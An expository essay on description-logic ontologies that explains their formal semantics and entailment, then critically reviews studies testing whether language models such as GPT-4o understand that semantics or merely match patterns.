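# Do language models understand the semantics of logical ontologies, or match patterns?

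## Concepts, roles and assertions, and what makes a statement follow from them

An ontology, in computer science, is a set of logical statements about classes of things, relations between things, and particular individuals. Biologists, physicians and engineers write ontologies so that a computer can derive unstated consequences of expert knowledge. Many ontologies are written in description logics, a family of formal languages for stating facts about classes and relations. In *A Description Logic Primer*, Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) trace these languages to the mid-1980s and count them among the main foundations of OWL, the ontology language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2004 and revised in 2009.

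Every description logic has an exact semantics, which defines mathematically when a statement is true and when it follows from others. Conventional programs called reasoners compute what follows by fixed rules. Language models are trained to predict text and have no such rules built in, yet they often answer correctly when given an ontology and asked what follows from it. Researchers disagree about what these answers show. The model may have grasped the semantics, or it may have picked up regularities in text that happen to lead to the right answer.

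Take an ontology of four lines:

1. Something is a parent exactly when it has a child.
2. Something is a grandparent exactly when it has a child who is a parent.
3. Nothing childless is a parent.
4. John has Mary as a child.

Suppose a user gives these lines to a language model and asks whether it follows that no grandparent is childless. The right answer is yes, and a model that gives it may have worked through lines 1 to 3. It may instead have matched the question to a form of argument common in logic textbooks (all A are B, no C is B, so no A is C). Or it may have answered without using the four lines at all, since anyone who knows the English words "grandparent" and "childless" knows that nothing is both. The answer "yes" is equally consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing exactly what it means for a statement to follow from an ontology.

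### The statements in symbols

Description logics have three kinds of names. A concept stands for a class of things, a role for a relation between two things, and an individual name for one particular thing. In symbols the four lines look like this:

1. Parent ≡ ∃hasChild.⊤
2. GrandParent ≡ ∃hasChild.Parent
3. Childless ⊑ ¬Parent
4. hasChild(john, mary)

The example adds line 3 to one that Glimm and Kazakov use to teach the subject in *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics*. The sign ⊑ means that every instance of the concept on the left is an instance of the concept on the right, and ≡ means that the two concepts have the same instances. The concept ⊤ contains everything, so ∃hasChild.⊤ contains everything that has at least one child of any kind. Line 3 is a negative inclusion, which states that two concepts have no instance in common.

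Lines 1 to 3 are general statements and make up the ontology's TBox. Line 4 is about named individuals, so it is an assertion and belongs to the ABox. It is a role assertion because it relates two individuals through a role. A concept assertion, such as Parent(mary), places one individual in a concept.

### Interpretations and extensions

These symbols have no meaning until an interpretation connects them to objects. An interpretation consists of a non-empty set of objects, called the domain, and a function that assigns a set of these objects to each concept name, a set of ordered pairs of them to each role name, and a single object to each individual name. The set assigned to a concept or role is that concept or role's extension. If I is an interpretation, Δᴵ is its domain and Cᴵ is the extension of the concept C.

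Here is an interpretation I with three objects, again adapted from Glimm and Kazakov:

- Δᴵ = {a, b, c}
- hasChildᴵ = {(a, b), (b, c)}
- Parentᴵ = {a, b}, GrandParentᴵ = {a}, Childlessᴵ = {c}
- johnᴵ = a, maryᴵ = b

So a has the child b, and b has the child c. The object c has no name, which the definition allows.

An interpretation specifies extensions only for the simple names. Fixed clauses, one for each way of building an expression, determine the extensions of longer expressions from these. The clause for inverse roles below follows *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), and the others follow Glimm and Kazakov.

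| Expression | Its extension in I | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C | Δᴵ ∖ Cᴵ | everything in the domain that is not a C |
| C ⊓ D | Cᴵ ∩ Dᴵ | everything that is both a C and a D |
| C ⊔ D | Cᴵ ∪ Dᴵ | everything that is a C or a D, or both |
| ∃r.C | {x : for some y, (x, y) ∈ rᴵ and y ∈ Cᴵ} | everything that stands in r to some C |
| ∀r.C | {x : for every y, if (x, y) ∈ rᴵ then y ∈ Cᴵ} | everything that stands in r only to Cs |
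| r⁻ | {(x, y) : (y, x) ∈ rᴵ} | the role r read backwards |

Two constants complete the list: ⊤ has the whole domain as its extension, and ⊥ has the empty set.

The clauses let us calculate the meaning of an expression. For example, ∃hasChild.Parent means "has some child who is a parent". The object a qualifies because its child b is in Parentᴵ. The object b does not qualify because its only child, c, is not a parent. The object c has no children, so the extension is {a}.

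Now take ∀hasChild.Parent, "has only children who are parents". As before, a qualifies and b does not, but this time c qualifies too, because it has no children and so has none who are not parents. The extension is {a, c}. Krötzsch and colleagues describe forgetting the things that have no successors as a common error, and Glimm and Kazakov mark this result with three exclamation marks. The concept for things that do have children, all of them parents, is ∃hasChild.⊤ ⊓ ∀hasChild.Parent, and its extension in I is {a}.

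Inverse roles work in the same mechanical way. The extension of hasChild⁻, the relation of having a parent, is {(b, a), (c, b)}, so ∃hasChild⁻.⊤ picks out b and c.

The extensions determine which statements are true in I. The statement C ⊑ D is true if Cᴵ is a subset of Dᴵ, and C ≡ D is true if the two sets are equal. An assertion C(a) is true if the object that the name a stands for is in Cᴵ, and r(a, b) is true if the corresponding pair is in rᴵ. All four lines of the ontology are true in I. The objects with a child are a and b, and these are the members of Parentᴵ. The only object with a child who is a parent is a, which is also the only member of GrandParentᴵ. The object c is not a parent, and the pair (a, b) is in hasChildᴵ.

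A model of an ontology is an interpretation in which every statement of the ontology is true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to the one in "language model". An ontology is satisfiable if it has at least one model. The interpretation I is a model of the four lines, so they are satisfiable.

### Entailment and countermodels

An ontology entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the ontology. In the model I, John is a grandparent because john stands for a and a is in GrandParentᴵ. But the four lines do not entail that John is a grandparent, because they leave open whether Mary has any children.

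The statement from the opening question, GrandParent ⊑ ¬Childless in symbols, holds in every model of the ontology. If an object x is in the extension of GrandParent in some model, then by line 2 x has a child who is a parent. So x has a child, and by line 1 x is a parent. By line 3, nothing in the extension of Parent is also in the extension of Childless, so x is not childless. If the model contains no grandparents, the inclusion still holds because the empty set is a subset of every set. The proof uses only the fact that the ontology is true in the model, so it applies to every model of the ontology.

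Now ask a similar question: does it follow that whatever is not a parent is childless? An English speaker will be inclined to accept it at once. Consider, however, a smaller interpretation K:

- Δᴷ = {a, b}
- hasChildᴷ = {(a, b)}
- Parentᴷ = {a}, GrandParentᴷ = ∅, Childlessᴷ = ∅
- johnᴷ = a, maryᴷ = b

All four lines are true in K. Only a has a child, and only a is a parent. No object has a child who is a parent, so the extension of GrandParent is empty. Line 3 holds because the extension of Childless is empty, and line 4 holds because (a, b) is in hasChildᴷ. But b is neither a parent nor in the extension of Childless, so ¬Parent ⊑ Childless is false in K. Line 3 excludes parents from the extension of Childless but does not require every non-parent to be in it.

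K is a countermodel, which is a model of the ontology in which a given statement is false. A single countermodel proves that the ontology does not entail the statement. K also shows that the ontology does not entail that John is a grandparent. The two "nearly identical" questions therefore have opposite answers, and a person who relied on the English words would answer only the first correctly.

### What the ontology leaves open

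Mary is a parent in I but not in K, so the four lines entail neither Parent(mary) nor ¬Parent(mary). Under the open-world assumption, a statement that neither follows from the ontology nor contradicts it is unknown. Databases normally treat missing facts as false, so someone who queries a table of parents and finds no row for Mary concludes that she is not one.

Koopmann and colleagues give a small example about academic hiring. In their ontology, anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview, and anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified. Alice has a journal paper and leads a group, so the ontology entails that she gets an interview. Bob has published at AAAI, but the ontology doesn't state that AAAI is a journal or that Bob has funding, so it doesn't entail that he gets an interview. It also doesn't entail that he is refused one, because in some models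 AAAI is a journal and Bob has funding.

The assumption also covers objects nobody has named. Krötzsch and colleagues describe an ontology in which Julia has many children, having many children means having at least three, and the only named child is John. The ontology is consistent, because a model can include other children without names. They trace a significant number of modelling errors to misconceptions such as seeing a contradiction here. They also report that people commonly misread an inclusion as a database constraint. Suppose all sons must be male, and John is recorded as a son with no sex given. A database with that constraint rejects the record, whereas an ontology with the corresponding inclusion entails that John is male.

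Adding statements to an ontology can never cancel a consequence, because a consequence is true in every model of the ontology. A new statement can only rule out models, and whatever was true in all the old ones is still true in those that remain. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

The unique name assumption requires that different individual names stand for different objects. Description logics in general do not make it, as Krötzsch and colleagues point out. Without it, the four lines have an odd model with a single object a, which is named by both john and mary and is its own child, parent and grandparent. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (Casini and Straccia, 2026) adopts the assumption for DL-Lite, a group of simple description logics designed for fast reasoning over large collections of data.

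The unique name assumption, under which different names refer to different individuals, can change the correct answer to a question. Suppose an ontology makes hasMother functional, so that nothing has more than one mother, and contains both hasMother(john, anne) and hasMother(john, maria). Without the assumption, it follows that Anne and Maria are the same person, but with it, the ontology has no model. A test that gives such a case to a language model has to state which convention applies, because otherwise an answer marked wrong may be correct under the other convention.

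### The standard tasks

Four kinds of question come up again and again, both in the practical use of ontologies and in tests of language models.

A subsumption question is whether every instance of a concept C must be an instance of a concept D, that is, whether the ontology entails C ⊑ D. The question about grandparents and the childless was of this kind. As another example, the ontology entails that every grandparent is a parent, but not that every parent is a grandparent, as K shows.

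Instance checking likewise tests whether the ontology entails C(a), where a is an individual. The four lines entail Parent(john), because John has a child in every model, but they don't entail Parent(mary). In *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested language models with instance checking to probe a concept's extension and with subsumption to probe its intension, the conditions a thing must meet to belong to the concept.

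An ontology is satisfiable if it has a model. Adding the assertion Childless(john) to the four lines makes them unsatisfiable, because line 4 implies that John is a parent, while line 3 and the new assertion imply that he is not. An unsatisfiable ontology entails every statement, since it has no model in which a statement could be false. In the DL-Lite languages that Casini and Straccia study, an ontology can be unsatisfiable only if it includes assertions about individuals, because an interpretation that leaves every concept and role empty makes all general statements true. A concept is satisfiable if it has an instance in at least one model of the ontology. Parent ⊓ Childless is not satisfiable, although the original four lines are.

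Query answering finds all the named individuals that fit a pattern in every model. If we add GrandParent(mary) to the original four lines and ask who has a child who has a child, Mary is an answer because in every model she has a child who is a parent. John is also an answer, because Mary is his child and has children. Both answers hold even though Mary's descendants are unnamed and may be different objects in different models. A search through the recorded child relations alone would return nobody, because the only recorded pair is John and Mary.

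The tasks are closely related. The ontology entails C ⊑ D exactly when C ⊓ ¬D is unsatisfiable with respect to it, meaning that no model of the ontology contains a C that is not a D. It entails C(a) exactly when adding ¬C(a) leaves it with no model. Instance checking is a special case of query answering. Programmers can therefore concentrate on one procedure and use it for the other tasks, though DL-Lite systems usually handle queries separately, by rewriting each query to take account of the TBox and then passing it to an ordinary database.

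### How a reasoner gets it right

Entailment can't be computed by checking every interpretation, because, as Krötzsch and colleagues note, there are infinitely many and some are infinitely large. HermiT and many other reasoners instead use tableau procedures, or variants of them, which search for a countermodel step by step. To test GrandParent ⊑ ¬Childless, such a program tries to construct an object that is both a grandparent and childless. It starts a diagram with one node labelled GrandParent and Childless. Line 2 adds the label ∃hasChild.Parent, and the rule for ∃ draws an arrow marked hasChild to a new node labelled Parent. Line 3 adds ¬Parent to the first node. By line 1 this amounts to ¬∃hasChild.⊤, which the program rewrites as ∀hasChild.⊥, which means that every child belongs to the empty concept. The rule for ∀ then adds ⊥ to the second node. Nothing can belong to ⊥, so the attempt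 fails. No step involved a choice, so there is no alternative to try, and the program reports that the statement follows. Where an "or" does allow a choice, both branches must fail before the program can report this.

A reasoner is sound if every entailment it reports is correct, and complete if it reports every entailment. Glimm and Kazakov show that this method is both for the basic description logic ALC, using two facts about the diagrams. First, a finished diagram without a clash describes an interpretation with the properties the program was looking for, so any countermodel the search finds is genuine. Second, if such an interpretation exists, the program can always apply its rules in a way that matches it and avoids a clash, so an exhaustive search will find a countermodel if there is one. They also prove that the procedure for testing ALC concepts always stops.

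The program's steps don't depend on what "grandparent" means, and they stay the same if the names are replaced with C1, C2 and C3. Glimm and Kazakov illustrate this with the faulty definition Father ≡ Male ⊔ Parent, which has "or" where it should have "and". A human reader spots the mistake immediately, but a reasoner uses only the form C ≡ D ⊔ E, which is legitimate, and correctly derives from it that all males are fathers. Philosophers have long disputed whether this sort of symbol manipulation could amount to understanding.

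### Three things "understanding the semantics" can mean

The phrase covers at least three abilities, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

Inferential competence is the ability to judge correctly what an ontology does and does not entail. A sound and complete reasoner has this ability for the whole of its logic, so researchers can use reasoners to mark language models' answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* describes a broader sense of the term, used by the philosopher Diego Marconi. For him, inferential competence is part of knowing a word, and it includes inferences based on the word's meaning, such as those a zoologist can draw about manatees. The standard for an ontology is stricter, because a conclusion that is true of real manatees but does not follow from the ontology's statements counts as a mistake.

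Grasp of truth conditions is the ability to work out whether a statement is true in a given interpretation, and to build interpretations that make it true or false. In the philosophy of language, Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of meaning for a language should state the conditions under which its sentences are true. One could test this ability by supplying the interpretation I, asking for the extension of ∀hasChild.Parent, and checking whether the answer includes the childless object c. One could also ask for a countermodel to ¬Parent ⊑ Childless and check the result line by line. It is possible to have this ability without inferential competence, or the reverse. A student who has memorised valid argument forms may judge many entailments correctly without being able to evaluate anything in I. Another may compute extensions on three objects without error but misjudge entailments in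 an ontology of several thousand statements, where the answer depends on all models and not just one.

Grasping reference means knowing which things in the world the names stand for. The formal semantics leaves this open by design. Krötzsch and colleagues write that an individual name is "just a syntactic identifier with no intrinsic meaning", and what whoever chose the name had in mind has no influence on what follows. Luca Gasparri makes the corresponding point about ordinary words in *Lexical Meaning in Truth-Conditional Semantics*. The semantics of a predicate such as "cat" leads us to expect that it will pick out some set of objects, but nothing in the semantics determines that this will be the set of cats. The linguist Barbara Partee similarly concluded in 1981 that formal semantics captures the structural side of what a speaker knows, and that singling out the intended interpretation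 takes some connection between language and the world.

Marconi calls the corresponding ability referential competence. People use it when they call a horse "horse", or look in a drawer and report whether there are spoons in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuropsychological evidence suggests that it is separable from inferential competence, since some patients have lost one and kept the other. The four-line ontology shows how far someone can have inferential competence without the referential kind. Suppose the objects are folders on a computer, hasChild relates a folder to each folder directly inside it, and Childless is the concept of an empty folder. If john names one folder and mary names a folder directly inside it, all four lines are true. Someone who took GrandParent to mean a folder with folders nested two deep could still judge every entailment of the ontology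 correctly.

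## The case for understanding from test scores on DL-Lite ontologies

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models understand the semantics of ontologies by giving them six standard tasks and counting the right answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMA3-8B from Meta, and concluded that language models do understand the semantics of concepts and roles, with some exceptions. Newer systems have long overtaken all three, so the scores are out of date, but anyone can repeat the reasoning from scores to understanding for a newer model that scores higher.

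### The argument

DL-Lite suits this kind of test because it is small. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2007) designed the family in *Tractable Reasoning and Efficient Query Answering in Description Logics* to cover common modelling jobs while keeping reasoning fast. In the core language, the left side of an inclusion is either a concept name or ∃R, which means everything related by the role R to something. The right side can be one of these or its negation. This is enough to state that every professor teaches someone, that every student has a tutor, and that no professor is a student. One extension adds inclusions between roles, and another adds functional roles, which relate each thing to at most one thing. DL-Lite has no "or" and no ∀, and it cannot define a grandparent as someone with a child who is a parent.

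Wang and colleagues pair instance checking with a concept's extension, and subsumption with its intension. In their example, the extension of "President of the U.S." includes Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and being a politician is part of its intension. They argue that a language model that succeeds at both tasks understands the model-theoretic semantics of concepts and roles, which is defined through interpretations and models. In the preprint's abstract, they write that language models understand this semantics "quite well", but they omit those words from the abstract published in November 2024.

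This argument has a gap regardless of the scores. In the formal semantics, a concept has an extension only relative to an interpretation. Mary was a parent in interpretation I but not in K, although both are models of the same four lines. Instance checking tests whether an individual belongs to a concept in every model, so it tests entailment, as subsumption does, rather than knowledge of an extension in a particular interpretation. None of the six tasks involved finding an expression's extension in a given interpretation or producing a countermodel. All but the syntax task measured inferential competence.

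The argument still has some force as an inference to the best explanation. Suppose a language model correctly answers questions about subsumption, instances, inverse roles and satisfiability, for ontologies about wheelchairs, stock exchanges and universities. A grasp of truth conditions would explain all of these results. The strength of that explanation depends on whether a simpler process would have produced the same scores.

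### The six tasks and their results

For subsumption and instance checking, Wang and colleagues loaded each ontology into the editor Protégé and ran the reasoner HermiT to list what follows from it. They then gave a language model the ontology and the list, and asked whether each item could be deduced from the ontology. They used three versions of the prompts for these two tasks and for syntax checking: one without rules or examples, one with the relevant rules, and one with both rules and examples.

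| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax checking | 150 well-formed statements and 150 versions with an error inserted | F1 of 88 to 100 for GPT-4o, 67 to 95 for LLaMA3-8B |
| Subsumption | 375 implications from five TBoxes | GPT-4o recognised all, the other two most |
| Instance checking | Five ontologies with 466 to 2,338 concept assertions | GPT-4o recognised all implications of the three smallest, the other two most; all three scored zero on the two largest |
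| Inverse and functional roles | 45 implications from inverse roles, 31 from functional ones | GPT-4o, the only one tested, recognised most |
| Query answering | 14 queries to a university ontology | GPT-4o, the only one tested, answered none fully correctly |
| Satisfiability | 67 inconsistent sets of statements, each with a consistent counterpart | F1 of 94.5 and 69.0 for GPT-4o on the two sources |

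F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). In the syntax task, precision is the share of the statements a language model accepted that were well formed, and recall is the share of the well-formed statements that it accepted.

The zeros in instance checking reflect the input limits of language models in 2024 and aren't evidence for or against an understanding of semantics. Wang and colleagues put the whole ontology into one prompt, and they report that the two largest ontologies exceeded the models' maximum input. A model can't work out what follows from a whole ontology if it receives only part of it. They also partly attribute the zeros to poor understanding, writing that the larger the ontology, the worse the understanding. But GPT-4o scored perfectly on the other three ontologies, with no sign of a gradual decline.

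### What a perfect score is worth

The case for understanding rests mainly on GPT-4o's perfect scores in subsumption and instance checking. Each score is the share of listed implications that the model recognised. HermiT derived every implication on the list from the ontology, so a program that answered "yes" to every item without reading the ontology would also score 100%.

The prompt's wording makes this worse. It lists the items under the heading "Logical Implications" and asks whether each of "these logical implications" can be deduced, so a reader who took the heading literally would answer yes to every item.

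GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3-8B missed some items. In one sample answer, a model rejects the claim that battery-powered wheelchairs are motorised wheelchairs because the TBox does not directly assert it. If the item came from HermiT's list of entailed statements, as the design requires, the answer is wrong, and the reasoning is a more serious error than the verdict, because a statement can follow from an ontology without appearing in it. In another sample answer, a model accepts that a certain assistant professor is a man on the ground that the ontology explicitly states it. If the ontology does state it, the item required only lookup, not inference.

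A milder bias towards "yes" is quite possible, however, and this measure would not detect it. The syntax task gives some reason to suspect one. The language models rarely rejected well-formed statements in that task but did accept faulty ones, such as ∃isConnectedTo ⊑ Organ⁻, which applies the sign for an inverse role to a concept. Without instructions, LLaMA3-8B had a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 67 on two of the five ontologies. With equal numbers of good and bad statements, a model that called every statement correct would get the same scores. The subsumption and instance tasks had no comparable bad statements to reveal such a bias, and the obvious remedy is to add matched statements that do not follow.

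Failures in this part of the study are therefore more informative than successes. A language model that recognises an implication on these lists may have reasoned or may just have agreed, whereas rejecting one is a mistake that agreement would have avoided.

### The negative-inclusion failure

Wang and colleagues suspected that the real ontologies tested only a small part of the logic. They collected 18 inference rules for DL-Lite: two that chain positive inclusions, eleven that involve negative inclusions, and five that apply general statements to individuals. Then they wrote five small ontologies by hand that together require every rule. The concepts have names like C1 and the roles have names like R1, so background knowledge about dogs or professors could not help a language model.

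The language models did well on the three ontologies that required only positive chains and rules for individuals. That is a point in favour of the case for understanding, though the yes-only measure weakens it here too. On the two ontologies that mostly required reasoning with negative inclusions, they did poorly. One of the rules they had to apply is this:

- C1 ⊑ C2 (every C1 is a C2)
- C3 ⊑ ¬C2 (no C3 is a C2)
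- therefore C1 ⊑ ¬C3 (no C1 is a C3)

If the circle for C1 lies inside the circle for C2, and the circle for C3 lies completely outside C2, then the circles for C1 and C3 can't overlap. To prove this using interpretations, let I be any model of the first two statements and x any object in C1ᴵ. By the first statement, x is in C2ᴵ. By the second, nothing in C2ᴵ is in C3ᴵ, so x is not in C3ᴵ. Since x and I were arbitrary, the conclusion holds in every model of the first two statements. For example, if dogs are mammals and no bird is a mammal, then no dog is a bird.

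The rules for roles work similarly. If having someone as a parent implies having them as an ancestor, and nobody's ancestor is immortal, then nobody's parent is immortal. A stranger group of rules concerns roles that exclude themselves. The statement R ⊑ ¬R means that every pair in R's extension is outside R's extension. Only the empty set satisfies this, so R relates nothing to anything. ∃R is therefore empty too, and ∃R ⊑ ¬∃R follows. This is easy to see by reasoning about sets, but someone looking for a familiar form of argument may find none that fits.

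The pattern of results fits better with a skill at following chains in one direction than with reasoning from something like a drawing of circles. If the language models had reasoned from such a drawing, they should have found the negative cases little harder than the positive ones. With C1 ⊑ C2 and C2 ⊑ C3, one can read off the conclusion from left to right, but C3 ⊑ ¬C2 has to be turned around first, into C2 ⊑ ¬C3. The size of the ontologies doesn't explain the failure, because each would fit on an index card, and neither does their vocabulary.

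A defender of understanding can fairly argue that people who know what sets are also make mistakes with negation, and that a slip in applying knowledge doesn't prove the knowledge is missing. But a person who slips usually recovers when asked to explain. Wang and colleagues also asked for reasons in this part of the study, and the language models gave incorrect explanations for conclusions that depend on negative inclusions.

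The failure is also a problem for the view that models match patterns. Two of the three prompts spelled out the rules, including the one worked through here, but Wang and colleagues report that this had limited effect. Applying a rule written in the prompt only requires matching letters to letters, which a competent pattern matcher should have been able to do.

### Tasks in which agreement does not pay

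Two of the tasks penalise a language model for agreeing too readily, and for the argument they matter more than the perfect scores.

The satisfiability task has the best design in the study. Wang and colleagues started with minimal inconsistent sets, which are sets of statements that cannot all be true together but can be once any one statement is removed. They used 29 such sets from a faulty ontology about economics and 38 from another called Maa-edas-iasted, and deleted one statement at random from each set to make a consistent counterpart. The two sets in each pair have nearly identical wording, so vocabulary is little help in telling which one is consistent.

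Here a constant answer earns a precision of 50 and a recall of 100, provided it is the answer that the scoring treats as positive. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7. Against that baseline the results look like this:

| | Economy sets, F1 | Maa-edas-iasted sets, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 68.0 | 55.3 |
| Constant answer | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On the economy sets, GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it classified 55 of 58 items correctly, far more than it would have by giving the same answer every time. This is the study's strongest evidence for inferential competence. The task also involves negation, at least if the sets resemble the example in the prompt, where master's students are both students and employees, no student is an employee, and John is a master's student. In that example, the negative inclusion applies directly to a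 named individual, without having to be reversed.

On the Maa-edas-iasted sets, which Wang and colleagues describe as more complex and richer in constructors, GPT-4o's figures work out to 50 correct answers out of 76, compared with an average of 38 for a coin toss. GPT-3.5 got only 48 right but has a higher F1 because it gave the positive answer 66 times, which tends to raise F1. So the competence was real, but it did not extend far beyond simple clashes. An understanding of what it means for a set of statements to have a model would not obviously be limited to them, although complicated sets take more steps to work out, which leaves more room for error.

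Query answering is even harder to get right, because the language model has to produce the names itself. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), an ontology of university life with 14 test queries. It answered none of them completely correctly. For five queries it found only a very small part of the answers, and for others it named the wrong individuals, such as Student2 and Student4 where the right answer was Student0, Student3 and Student9. But the researchers had split the ontology into ten parts and entered them one after another, so a language model that lost track of the earlier parts would fail even if it understood the semantics. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4o is unreliable as a query engine than that it doesn't understand the semantics.

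### Functional roles and the two readings of a name

Wang and colleagues also found GPT-4o's explanations reasonable for inverse and functional roles. Such explanations are hard to judge, as the functional-role items show. The researchers took an assertion with a functional role, such as WorksAt(drBrown, regionalHospital), added a second assertion, WorksAt(drBrown, x3), and asked whether x3 is the same as regionalHospital. GPT-4o said that it is, explaining that Dr Brown can work at only one hospital.

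"Yes" is the right answer, but the reason depends on the unique name assumption. Calvanese and colleagues adopt this assumption for DL-Lite, so x3 and regionalHospital are two different objects and the ontology has no model, like the earlier one that gave John two mothers. It entails that x3 is the hospital only because an ontology with no model entails every statement, including that Dr Brown is the hospital. The added assertion would also make every other item about this ontology trivially true, including those on inverse roles.

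Artale, Calvanese and colleagues (2014) note in *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* that DL-Lite usually adopts the unique name assumption, while OWL does not and instead uses explicit statements that names are equal or unequal. GPT-4o's explanation fits OWL's convention, under which the two names must stand for the same hospital.

Perhaps the researchers meant x3 as an unknown, in which case the assumption would not apply to it. But they describe the items as involving three constants, and their summary of the semantics, which draws on Calvanese and colleagues, does not mention the assumption. So GPT-4o gave the expected verdict, but its reason is sound in OWL and unsound in DL-Lite as its designers defined it. GPT-4o may have recognised which convention the researchers had in mind, or it may have repeated the usual remark about functional roles without considering any convention. Its "yes"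 would be marked correct in either case.

In one example in the study's appendix, the ontology states that WorksIn is functional, that John works in Google, and that John works in x. The item is "x ≡ John", which would make John his own workplace. The sample answer is that this is true, with the explanation, correct for OWL, that x must be Google. Without the unique name assumption, "x ≡ John" does not follow, because the ontology holds when john names one object, google and x both name another, and WorksIn contains only the pair (john, google). The item may be a misprint, since the recipe described in the study would produce "x ≡ Google". If it is not, the model agreed to a false statement while giving a good argument for a different one, and the scoring would have counted that as a success. One doubtful example proves little about GPT-4o, but it illustrates why a verdict and its explanation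 should be marked separately.

### Later tests

Three later studies used different systems and, more usefully, different kinds of question. Each includes items on which agreement is the wrong answer.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on OWL Lite Reasoning* (2025), Damiano and Orciuoli asked six language models 53 yes-or-no questions about the LUBM ontology. Accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94% for Llama 4 Maverick. They did not report how many of the correct answers were "yes", so there is no baseline to compare these figures with. One question asks whether Y must be part of Z if X is part of both Y and Z. The expected answer is no, but QwQ-32B and Llama 3 70B answered yes, citing the transitivity of "part of". Transitivity supports a conclusion when X is part of Y and Y is part of Z. A countermodel has three objects, x, y and z, and a "part of" relation containing only the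 pairs (x, y) and (x, z). The relation is transitive and both premises are true, but y is not part of z. A language model able to build this countermodel would have seen the answer, so the error looks very much like matching a familiar pattern.

Llama 4 Maverick correctly answered the question about transitivity and explained why transitivity doesn't apply. It was also the only one of the six models to answer correctly that being head of something is a sub-role of being a member of it, because heading it is a sub-role of working for it, which is a sub-role of membership. The other five answered no, and most of their explanations described what to check without checking it. The question required only a plain positive chain, the easiest kind of inference in the DL-Lite study. The models may have failed because they received only passages that a similarity search had retrieved from the ontology,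 and the search may have missed a link. The number of steps doesn't explain the errors, since four of the six models did better on two-step questions than on one-step questions.

These scores are also hard to read as evidence about OWL semantics, because Damiano and Orciuoli told the language models to treat as false anything the ontology does not explicitly state. Databases follow this convention, but OWL uses the open-world assumption. A language model that applied OWL's semantics would have had to leave some questions open, which the answer format did not allow.

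In *OntoURL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open language models on a much larger set of 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies. They report that the models are proficient at "understanding" but weak at reasoning. However, the understanding questions are about a named ontology that the models are not given, such as which definition of "calyx" the Plant Ontology gives. The better models answered around 90% of these correctly. Answering them takes knowledge of botany and other fields, which has little to do with formal semantics. Such knowledge can also help with some of the reasoning questions. One asks for the inferred superclass of "Malt friability", and anyone who knows that malt comes from barley can easily guess the right option, "Barley trait".

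In the task closest to the formal semantics, models judge whether each of 2,560 description-logic expressions is satisfiable. A typical unsatisfiable expression requires both zero and three of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues balanced the two answers, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%. The 16 language models in their main comparison scored between 51.1% and 68.9%. Size made almost no difference. Qwen2.5 scored 67.9% with 3 billion parameters and 68.4% with 72 billion, whereas its score on inferred superclasses rose from 81.5% to 92.1%. More training and more parameters evidently gave the models more knowledge of the subject matter, but that knowledge did not help with the logic.

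These low scores should also be discounted somewhat. The instructions allowed only "true" or "false" as output, and a limit of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, would have cut short any language model that tried to work through the problem. HermiT judged each expression inside a temporary ontology. If that ontology kept the statements of the original, some verdicts depended on statements that the language models never saw. The scores show that the models could not tell whether a concept can have instances when they had to answer immediately. They don't show what the models could do if they were allowed to write out their reasoning.

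*Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, by Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues in the journal *Semantic Web*, avoids two limitations of the DL-Lite study, the lack of ∀ and the yes-only measure. It gave four language models 82 statements from ontologies that students had built, along with the students' own descriptions of what they meant, and asked whether each statement expressed the intention. Suppose a student means that every wedding has at least one guest, but attaches the condition to guests instead of weddings. The statement then requires every guest to attend a wedding. Noticing the mistake requires working out what would make the statement true and comparing that with the intention, so this task tests understanding of truth conditions better than anything in the DL-Lite study.

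The experts judged 56 of the 82 statements correct, counting three that were correct only on an assumption the student had not made explicit. Calling every statement correct would score 68.3%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 shared the best accuracy, 70.7%, which is only two more statements right. GPT-4o found 10 of the 26 faulty statements and wrongly flagged 8 correct ones, while DeepSeek V3 found 23 and wrongly flagged 21. Neither was much use as a judge, though DeepSeek V3 could pick out statements for a human to check. The task is also hard for people, and the two experts who first marked each statement did not always agree.

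The language models did better when they had to write the statement themselves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a correct one in 79% of cases, which a habit of answering yes cannot explain. This is fairly good evidence that the models grasp some of what the constructors mean. The three systems that could write valid syntax were each right more than 80% of the time with ∃, but in only 7 or 8 cases out of 13 with ∀. Of the four ∀-statements that students had got wrong, no language model repaired more than one. A ∀-statement is true of anything that lacks the relation, which is why the childless object c counted as having only children who are parents. Similarly, "Every professor works only at universities" is true of a professor with no job, so it does not express the intention that professors should work at a university. In several cases the phrase "exactly one" led GPT-4o to add an unrequested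 ∀, so that an outfit with exactly one pair of shoes could include no other clothing.

Tsaneva and colleagues also told the language models what kind of mistake each of the students' faulty statements contained, and had experts grade the models' explanations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 interpreted 28 of 29 faulty statements fully correctly. Llama 3.3 gave a complete account of the unintended consequences in 11 cases and a false one in 9. All four models used the technical vocabulary almost without error, but correct terms accompanied wrong inferences too often to be a sign that an inference was right. The researchers warn that correct vocabulary can create an "illusion of expertise", and the same caution applies to the reasonable-sounding explanations in the DL-Lite study.

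## The case that language models match patterns in training text

Suppose that on an exam about ontologies, the right answer is usually "yes" for long ontologies and "no" for short ones. A student who notices this can beat chance by counting lines. Length is then a surface regularity, a feature that correlates with the right answer without making it right. On the view that language models match patterns, they learn many such regularities, most too intricate for a person to notice, and score close to 100% by combining them.

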